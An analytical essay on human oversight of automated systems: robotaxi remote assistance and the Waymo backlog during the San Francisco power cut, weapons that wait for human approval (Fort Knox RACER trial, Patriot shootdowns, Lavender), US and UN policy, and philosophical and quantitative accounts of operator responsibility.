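A car could weigh an agent's answer against its own evidence in the following way. Suppose its sensors put the chance that a bus has active signals at 70%, and agents answer this type of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to 4.5%:

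(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

This makes the agent's answer look convincing, but the car should also consider the consequences of a mistake. If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. The chance here is higher, so the car should wait even though the agent is probably right. If the chance based on the sensor data had been 99%, it would still be about two in three after a "No", and the car should clearly reject the answer.

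An independent second "No" from an equally reliable agent would bring the 4.5% down to about 0.1%, low enough for the car to go. But two agents who look at the same obstructed picture will tend to make the same mistake, so the second should at least see a later view or one from another camera.

Under a simpler rule, a "Yes" could keep the car stopped, but a "No" could not release it until the car had detected the stop arms folding away or a second agent had checked a new picture. This rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on, and it would add to the agents' work. Those drawbacks seem acceptable near children, but the rule would be excessive for a traffic cone.

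These calculations need a reliable starting figure, but software that is uncertain about a scene may also misjudge how uncertain it is. KnowNo's prediction sets would not help, because the method assumes the person's answer is correct. Nobody outside Waymo knows how much weight its software gave to the flashing lights in Austin, or whether the sensor data still conflicted with the agent's answer when the car drove off.

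### The San Francisco power cut

The agents' answers can also arrive too late. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally it asks an agent for confirmation first, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they also sent many requests in a short time, which created a backlog. In some cases the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over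 and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

In normal traffic, cars mostly request help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out and a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a power cut, many cars request help at the same time for the same reason. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars request help at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, and the average wait is about three and a half. If only half the agents hold the right certificate, both waits double.

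A steady stream of requests can also overwhelm the agents if it exceeds their capacity. The same 70 agents can keep up with 130 requests a minute. At 150, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and each new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. Waiting cars can lengthen the queue further, because a car stopped at a junction may block others, which then need help getting around it.

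Waymo has not published the number of requests, the longest wait or the number of agents available that day. At 30 seconds each, 70 agents could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes, and Waymo says its cars ask for confirmation only occasionally. A backlog suggests that the requests arrived very close together, that answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or that far fewer than 70 agents were free. Poor mobile connections may have contributed, since the agents rely on camera views that need a lot of bandwidth.

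The power cut also shows that at least some of Waymo's cars were in practice waiting for permission rather than advice. Waymo itself says that slow answers held up traffic, and a car that could always do without an answer would not block traffic while waiting for one.

Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars when an area has lost power, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Sharing this information across the fleet can replace thousands of separate questions. It works like a standing instruction, so a mistake would affect every car at once. The danger seems modest here because each car can still detect whether a light is working.

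A remedy for power cuts may not help in other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, damage the mobile network and leave rubble in the road, so cars might need help from remote staff more often when it is harder to reach them.

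Waymo says a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A useful test would simulate hundreds of cars doing this at once on crowded streets, where they would compete for the same parking spaces.

### What incident reports cannot show

Most public evidence about these services comes from individual incidents. The first federal inquiry into Waymo and school buses began with one media report about a car in Atlanta, the only incident then on file according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In Austin, stop-arm cameras on the bus recorded the vehicles that passed it, but a mistake in front of a bus without cameras might never have been discovered.

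Waymo's defence has a similar gap. When the NTSB opened its investigation, the company said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and performed better than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* also quotes the company as saying that human drivers in the Austin district committed more than 10,000 violations a year, compared with about two dozen by Waymo's cars at the time.

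There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals do not show which group is safer. Also, the thousands of encounters were nationwide, while the two dozen violations came from one city. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group came upon a stopped bus with its signals on, in the same place and over the same period.

The value of remote assistance is even harder to judge, because when an answer helps, usually no incident occurs. In a hypothetical example, agents answer 10,000 requests, and the software has already made a provisional judgement in each case.

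| Software's provisional judgement | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,900 | 100 |
| Wrong | 950 | 50 |

If the cars always follow the agents' answers, they make 150 mistakes instead of the 1,000 they would have made alone. Investigators might hear about some of the 150, including cases where an agent overrode a correct judgement by the car. They would not hear about the 950 mistakes that agents prevented, so a very useful service would look like a source of error if they judged it by incidents alone.

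The agents' advantage can disappear as the software improves. If better software made only 100 mistakes in 10,000 such cases while the agents still made 150, always following the agents would add 50 mistakes. A company that didn't regularly compare the two error rates could keep asking the agents out of caution for years without noticing that this made the cars worse.

Outsiders would need to know how many requests the cars sent, how many answers changed what a car did, and how many of those answers were right. They would also need to know the longest waits, because the average can be a few seconds even if waits were very long on a single day. Waymo already reviews a sample of its agents' answers for correctness, so it could publish an error rate for each type of question without revealing how its software works.

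## Weapons that wait for a human to approve an attack

A weapon that waits for approval cannot fire until a person agrees, and a shot cannot be undone. The person's decision therefore matters more than a remote agent's answer to a Waymo car, which the car can reject. In a DARPA demonstration on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, a US Army base in Kentucky, four driverless ground vehicles searched for simulated enemies, and a person had to approve any attack.

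### The exercise at Fort Knox

The vehicles came from RACER, a programme that began in 2021. DARPA describes the programme's main product as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any suitably equipped ground vehicle off-road, without GPS or a route mapped in advance.

The exercise began with a tip, based on satellite images, about a simulated threat. An operator assigned the mission to the vehicles. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the Army's article, the operator only has to mark a grid over passable ground, and the vehicles then find their way with their own sensors.

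One vehicle went ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. It carried a drone in a closed box. In a real mission, the drone could have flown closer to look or to attack. Two more vehicles moved up to cover the first, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle came forward to assess the scene.

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said the robots' movement and detections were all autonomous. "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," he added. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes this remark from DARPA's account.

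The operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. Gregory said that the operator had full control over what to do with what the robots saw, which is a narrower claim than full control over the whole attack. By the time an image arrived, the software had already set the vehicles' exact paths, and therefore their viewpoints. It had also determined which shapes counted as possible targets and how much of the surroundings to show.

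How closely the software crops the image could strongly affect the operator's decision. If it crops tightly around a truck, the operator can see clearly that the truck is military, but not that a family is sheltering ten metres behind it. A wider picture would take more time and radio capacity, but the decision to attack depends on the surroundings as well as the target.

An approval can also go out of date. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres in 20 seconds, and may by then be beside a house. Either the approval has to expire quickly, or the software has to determine whether the scene still matches the one the operator approved, which leaves part of the decision to the machine.

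OKDIARIO notes that the Army published no figures for hits, misses or response times. The exercise showed that the vehicles could work together and that the sequence could include an approval step. It did not test how well anyone would use that step with real people near the target. DARPA planned another trial for December, with soldiers.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The best-documented failures of this arrangement involve Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Because the dead were allies, their governments had reason to investigate and the flight records to do so.

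Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, whose findings were published in May 2004, the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, got no reply, and fired. They had about a minute to decide.

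The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and named several contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the query modes.

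This crew checked the machine's label before acting, but the check failed because neither a hostile missile nor an aircraft with a broken transponder sends an identification signal. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But it is hard to ask people to wait when they believe a missile is seconds away.

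On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot system had misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, the crew received an order to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. Central Command's public findings do not include that detail. If it is right, an order meant only to prepare the launchers had the effect of approving an attack.

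The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in January 2005. It named three weaknesses: poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight.

The board also explained why even a very accurate classifier could be dangerous. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew told only that the software was 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft would not have known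 this.

### What sources said about Lavender

Lavender is Israeli decision-support software, not a robot. It supplies names to intelligence officers and has no sensors or weapons of its own. It is relevant because the dispute about it concerns how carefully people check a machine's output before approving an attack. The evidence is much weaker than for Patriot because it consists of anonymous testimony that the Israeli military disputes.

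For *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that the Lavender software rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. They also said that the military allowed officers to use the lists widely after a manual check of several hundred names suggested that about 90% were right.

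One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described his role as a "stamp of approval". Sources said the check mostly consisted of making sure the target was a man. Such a check would catch the software's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man because he had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's phone.

If both reported figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or one in ten, did not belong there. One officer could have checked every name for 20 seconds each in just over 200 hours. These figures don't measure how many people were killed, because a mark did not always lead to a strike.

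Sources also said that the number of names depended on where the military set the threshold for counting someone as a militant. The filter applied that threshold before any officer looked at a name, so it influenced who might die.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that such systems are only tools for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

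The military's reply and the testimony conflict over what the software did. They conflict less about the review. The reply describes a rule requiring an independent examination, and the military could have had that rule even if some officers spent 20 seconds on an examination, as a few say they did. Neither account shows how long the typical review took or how many names officers rejected.

### What the American directive requires

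Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still current in spring 2026. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack, though it is often read that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets conditions for developing and using such weapons. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning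 can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when, how and why to use the weapon.

An autonomous weapon still has to work in realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It has to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials have to approve the weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

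A weapon that attacks only the targets a human operator has selected counts as "semi-autonomous" and is generally exempt from the senior review. The approval step at Fort Knox is therefore stricter than what the directive requires of every weapon, and it would also make an armed version of these vehicles easier to field.

That exemption depends heavily on what counts as "selected". If software finds a vehicle, labels it hostile and sends a cropped picture, an operator who presses "approve" has selected the target in a formal sense. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected to this category in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, arguing that it could cover machines that hunt for targets almost entirely on their own. The directive partly addresses this objection by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system cannot do. But it sets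 no minimum time for a decision and does not list what the operator must see.

### The talks in Geneva

At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can weaken any text. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate", as its president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

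A group of government experts will now develop the instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the agreement a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

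Thöni said that the next stage should work out which weapons international humanitarian law already forbids and which lawful ones countries could regulate. The instrument may not cover a robot that waits for approval if the experts decide that any human approval makes a weapon non-autonomous.

### Why a filter might make attacks more careful

Supporters of filtering can argue that without it, a soldier searching a hillside through binoculars under fire also sees only part of the scene, and is tired and afraid. A robot can watch the same hillside from several angles and pick out the few places that need a decision, so the operator can concentrate on those places instead of searching.

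An unmanned vehicle can also wait before firing because it has no crew aboard to protect. The Patriot crew fired partly because they believed they were about to die. If a robot at Fort Knox had hesitated and lost a duel, the Army would have lost only a machine. An operator in a safe room can therefore ask for a second view or let a doubtful target go. This is probably the best argument for the design, but it holds only if commanders accept losing robots and don't punish operators for caution.

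Some filtering is unavoidable when a few operators supervise many robots. If a brigade had 100 robots and each reported three possible targets an hour, five operators would each have one minute per report, even if they did nothing else. Without a filter, they would have to watch 100 video streams.

Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study that gives this case some support. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of launched drones and similar devices. They fought a human-controlled opposing force, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. But workload is a poor measure of judgment, because someone who approves every target after a glance may also report a light workload.

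### What an approval in seconds is worth

Critics of rapid approval argue that a summary does not give operators all the information they need to decide whether to attack. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A label and a cropped picture may help an operator identify a fighter, but judging whether the harm would be excessive also requires knowing who else is nearby, what the attack would achieve, and whether waiting an hour would reduce that harm.

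On this view, an operator with 20 seconds and no other information can formally refuse an attack, but in practice the software's output determines the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, makes this worse. Requiring approval may also make the people involved less careful. A programmer can tolerate a loose threshold because an operator will review the results, and the operator can approve quickly, assuming the programmers tested the threshold.

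This argument is convincing for attacks on people in towns, where the decision depends mostly on context. It is less convincing for intercepting an incoming missile over open desert, where there may be only a few seconds to decide and refusing to fire can also kill people.

The time available is also only part of the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had three times as long as the officer in Abraham's account, and spent some of it on a check. But they lacked independent information, such as another unit's radar track of the same aircraft. Requiring 60 seconds for every approval would have changed nothing that night, but a rule that required a second source before firing might have saved the Tornado. That rule could also have exposed the crew to a real missile.

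### Limits on place, time and target

Others would have the human decide earlier. A commander might allow robots to attack only tanks, along two kilometres of road, for three hours after the last civilians have left. The commander could spend a day on this decision, with maps and legal advice. The limits would still apply if the enemy jammed the radio link, whereas a system that needs approval for each attack would have to stop or act without it.

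The ICRC favours binding limits of this general type. It wants countries to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the development and use of the rest. Someone can support such limits and still want a person to approve each attack. The argument for replacing approval with limits is that a careful decision made in advance is better than a hurried one made just before an attack.

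Some of the best evidence for that argument comes from the Tornado inquiry. The British board wanted Patriot's criteria to be much tighter and to reflect the missiles Iraq was known to have. If programmers had set such criteria before the war, the software might never have labeled the Tornado hostile, and the Patriot crew would not have had an attack to approve.

But the same case shows the weakness of limits on targets. Patriot's self-defence rule already restricted the crew to dangerous classes of target, and the Tornado met the definition. A robot that may attack only tanks will attack a tractor if its software misclassifies it as a tank. Limits on place and time are more dependable, since the machine needs only its position and a clock to apply them, but the facts that justified them can change. If a bus full of refugees turns onto the road in the second hour, the commander's decision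 was based on a situation that no longer exists.

Advance limits therefore look like a better foundation than approval, but a poor replacement for it where the communications link works and the operator has time to look. An operator can properly examine three targets on an empty road before approving them, but not 300 in a city.

### Which facts would decide, and why they are secret

The most useful evidence would be a record of every target the software proposed, whether approved or rejected, with what the operator saw, how long they took to decide, and what was actually there. The rejection rate alone is not enough, because a very low rate could mean either that the filter is excellent or that the review is a formality.

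The rate at which operators reject proposed targets is much more informative when combined with an error rate. Suppose 10% of the proposed targets are wrong and operators reject only 1% of all proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, operators have approved nine of every ten wrong targets.

A fair test of filtering would also give other operators the same scenes without a filter. Fewer wrong targets approved in the same time by the operators with filtered images would be evidence for the filter. Armies could measure the value of human approval by planting known mistakes, such as an ambulance labelled hostile, among the proposals in an exercise and counting how many the operators approved. DARPA could do this in its trials with soldiers and also compare cropped images with wide ones. Investigators judging limits set in advance would need to know how often the situation inside the permitted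 area changed before the permitted time ran out.

Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep much of this secret. An enemy who knew Patriot's criteria could design a missile that didn't meet them, and one who knew how long operators take to decide could try to overwhelm them. Armed forces also have less respectable reasons, such as not wanting to publish error rates that would be evidence against them.

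After a strike on a building, it can be impossible to establish who was inside and whether they were fighters. The force that fired may be unable to reach the site or unwilling to investigate. Reviewers who count everyone killed as a militant unless someone proves otherwise will also find very few errors.

Congress has asked the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Weapons that wait for an operator to select each target probably fall outside that request, because the directive does not class them as autonomous. Clearer records that a human approved each attack would therefore reduce what the Pentagon has to report about how the human decided.

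## Who is responsible for the outcome

A log entry showing that a person approved an action does not settle whether that person is responsible for the result, because the robot may have filtered out the fact that mattered.

Suppose a robot searches the basement of a collapsed building. Its cameras show an empty room, but its microphone picks up faint knocking. Its filter gives the sound a low score and drops it. The operator sees only the pictures and tells the robot to mark the room clear. A crew then brings in a digger, and a man trapped behind a wall dies. Any careful operator would have given the same instruction on the same evidence.

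*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible": the duties that come with a role, a person's causal contribution to an outcome, legal liability and moral responsibility. The basement operator had a duty to decide whether rooms were clear, and the operator's answer helped cause the death. It does not follow that the operator deserves blame or owes damages.

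### When nobody seems to be responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable actions. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

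Matthias first describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross and steers itself into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

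On this account, the basement operator is not responsible for the death, because the operator did not know about the knocking. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on why the filter dropped the sound. If engineers set a fixed threshold, they can be held responsible for it, because they could have tested it on faint knocking. But if the filter adjusted itself after operators on earlier searches rejected dozens of noisy recordings, nobody chose the rule that failed. Even then, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

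In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. He asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what we would normally call a war crime. He considers the programmers, the commander and the machine itself, and finds none of these answers satisfactory. He also holds that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

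Requiring an operator to approve a weapon's attacks does not always settle who is responsible for the outcome. If the software crops a family out of the picture of a target, the operator who approves the attack cannot justly bear responsibility for the family's deaths, and someone else would have to answer for the cropping.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that present-day cars and military robots do not act independently of people. He describes them as partners in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage, which leaves much less room for a responsibility gap. In the basement case, this directs attention to the rescue service, which chose the robot, set its task and could have had the threshold changed.

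A commander can be responsible for deciding to use a weapon that will sometimes make mistakes, even without foreseeing a particular mistake. A firm can owe compensation even if nobody was careless, since many countries' product liability laws do not require proof of fault. Some philosophers reject Sparrow's premise that a just war needs a responsible individual for every death. They argue that it needs a fair distribution of risk instead.

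These replies work well for compensation and for reckless decisions to deploy a robot, but less well for blame when everyone took reasonable care. If the service had tested the filter on 1,000 realistic recordings and found two misses, using it might have been a good decision. The man's death could then be an accident for which someone owes compensation, even though no one deserves blame.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

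The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that the nearest human operator will be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. In a 2019 paper, she introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technical system and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and many accounts blamed the accident on operator error. Other instruments showed signs of the leak, so these operators had more information than the operator in the basement.

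Ordinary record-keeping can also shift blame to the operator, even if nobody intends it. The log of the basement search contains the operator's name, the time and the answer "clear". The threshold that filtered out the knocking is a number in a settings file, and a dozen people may have helped choose it. An investigator who starts with the log will find the operator first.

Elish's idea describes where blame tends to fall, but an operator can still be at fault. If the robot had played the knocking and the operator had ignored it, much of the blame placed on the operator would be fair.

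### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including its human members, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for the system.

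The basement search fails the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to keep searching if somebody might be alive, and the knocking was evidence that somebody was. But the robot and its operator did what they would have done without the knocking. The operator's approval did not help, since it did not depend on the knocking either. A robot that reliably stopped at the sound of knocking would meet this condition better, even if it never asked anyone for approval.

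The tracing condition depends on who knew what. Suppose an audio engineer knew the filter's threshold but not how much rubble muffles sound, while the rescue chief knew about rubble but had never heard of the threshold. Together they had the necessary knowledge, but neither had all of it, so the condition fails. The rescue service could fix this by having one person learn both facts and approve the filter before its first use. That becomes harder if the filter is a large neural network whose response to unusual sounds nobody can predict well. The service might then have to use a simpler filter or limit where the robot works.

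### Measuring the operator's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University tried to put a number on a person's causal responsibility. They use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of zero. For a machine that gives yes-or-no advice, their measure is:

responsibility = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

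*Z* is the action taken and *Y* is the machine's output. H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before the output is known, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the action that the machine's output does not remove. It runs from 0, if the output fully determines the action, to 1, if the two are unrelated. The general version replaces *Y* with everything in the machine, including its sensor readings, analysis and the action it selects.

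Suppose a machine says yes half the time and an operator departs from its answer at random in 5% of cases. Without the machine's output, the operator's answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(*Z*) is 1. With it, the only uncertainty is whether this is one of the rare departures:

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. If the operator departs from the machine in 30% of cases, the share is about 0.88.

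Douer and Meyer then calculated a perfectly rational operator's share of responsibility when using a weapon that classifies targets. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share drops below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share can rise again if the designers and the operator disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has reason to rely less on the weapon.

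They also found that, if time is not a factor, an operator who must approve each attack can have the same share of responsibility as one who can only veto it, because both combine the same information to reach the same decision. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since such policies may give a person a duty without much influence.

### Random disagreement raises the score

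An operator can raise this score without making better decisions. In the following example, the machine is right in 90% of cases and makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

| Operator | Departs from the machine | Causal share | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Departs at random | 5% | 0.29 | 86% |
| Corrects every machine error and nothing else | 10% | 0.47 | 100% |
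| Departs at random | 30% | 0.88 | 66% |

The perfect operator scores about half as high as the one who overrides the machine at random in 30% of cases. If a regulator required a minimum score of 0.5, the best operator in the table would fail and the worst would pass.

The measure gives another odd result when all of the operator's information comes through the robot. If an operator looks at every picture carefully and always gives the same answer to the same picture, the pictures fully determine the answers, so the general formula gives the operator a share of zero. An operator who answers inconsistently gets a higher share. The result also depends on which parts of the machine the analyst includes. If the analyst includes only the robot's label, such as "possible victim", the careful operator's share can be well above zero.

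Douer and Meyer's score measures how much an operator influences the action, not how good the operator's decisions are, so even an operator who overrides the machine at random has influence. The score is useful for finding operators who have almost no influence, but showing that the human contribution is valuable also requires a measure of accuracy.

The score is also an average over many cases, while an inquiry usually concerns one. They describe an older measure that gives each party to an event a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action would have made the difference. In the basement, a different answer from the operator would have saved the man without any other change, so *N* is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1, even though the operator's average share could be zero. The filter also gets 1 if playing the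 knocking would have stopped the operator from marking the room clear.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents three measures of human responsibility for use after an event, two of which apply to a single past interaction. The results depend on the system's design and reliability, the operator's role and authority, and chance. The measures can't be used on their own to determine whether the operator deserves blame, because they leave out what the operator could reasonably have known.

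### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of short, intact items or long, defective ones. The batches overlapped in length, and they varied the overlap to make students better or worse at the task. A red or green signal showed the machine's verdict. Each student did 100 trials with a weaker machine, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a stronger one, which was right 87% of the time.

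The researchers compared the share a perfectly rational person would have, the share they observed, and the students' own ratings of their contribution.

| Student | Machine | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

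Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was weaker students with the stronger machine, who overrode it far too often and had nearly four times the calculated influence. Together, the students and the machine scored 2.0 on a standard scale of ability to tell the items apart, while the machine alone scored 2.3. If both kinds of error are equally common, those scores correspond to roughly 84% and 87% of items right. These students would have done better by following the machine every time, which illustrates the objection that a higher share need not mean better judgment.

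A second experiment with 30 students repeated this condition and found a share of 0.43. It also tested an equally capable machine with a strong bias towards red, which marked about 80% of items as defective. With this machine, the calculated share rose to 0.73 and the observed share to 0.85, and students' ratings of their own contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. The students had noticed that the machine's priorities differed from theirs and relied on it less.

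Across both experiments, people's sense of how much they had contributed broadly matched their actual influence, but it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. In this simple task, students learned after each trial whether they had been right. A search robot's operator seldom learns this, and cannot judge how good a filter is from results that never appear on the screen.

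### Whom the public blames

People outside the system tend to judge it differently from people inside it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018 preprint; published in 2020) describes hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the second driver overrode a safe decision. In others, the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

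When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more. A machine driver scored 68 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when its backup was another machine, and 57 for the same mistake when its backup was a human. In a second study, a fully autonomous car scored 76, while a car that a person was supposed to supervise scored 60.

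People rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so a lower opinion of the machine's competence does not explain this effect. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might not hold makers of shared-control cars responsible enough for faults, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed.

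In the basement case, the filter made a mistake and the operator made none, given what was on the screen. The findings suggest that the public would blame the filter if they understood this. But an outsider who reads only that the operator marked an occupied room clear will see two mistakes and may blame the operator more.

People may blame a person for an accident even when they know that the person could not have prevented it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people blame a driver for crashes the driver could not reasonably avoid. Its participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and whether the driver would be aware of the situation and able to take control.

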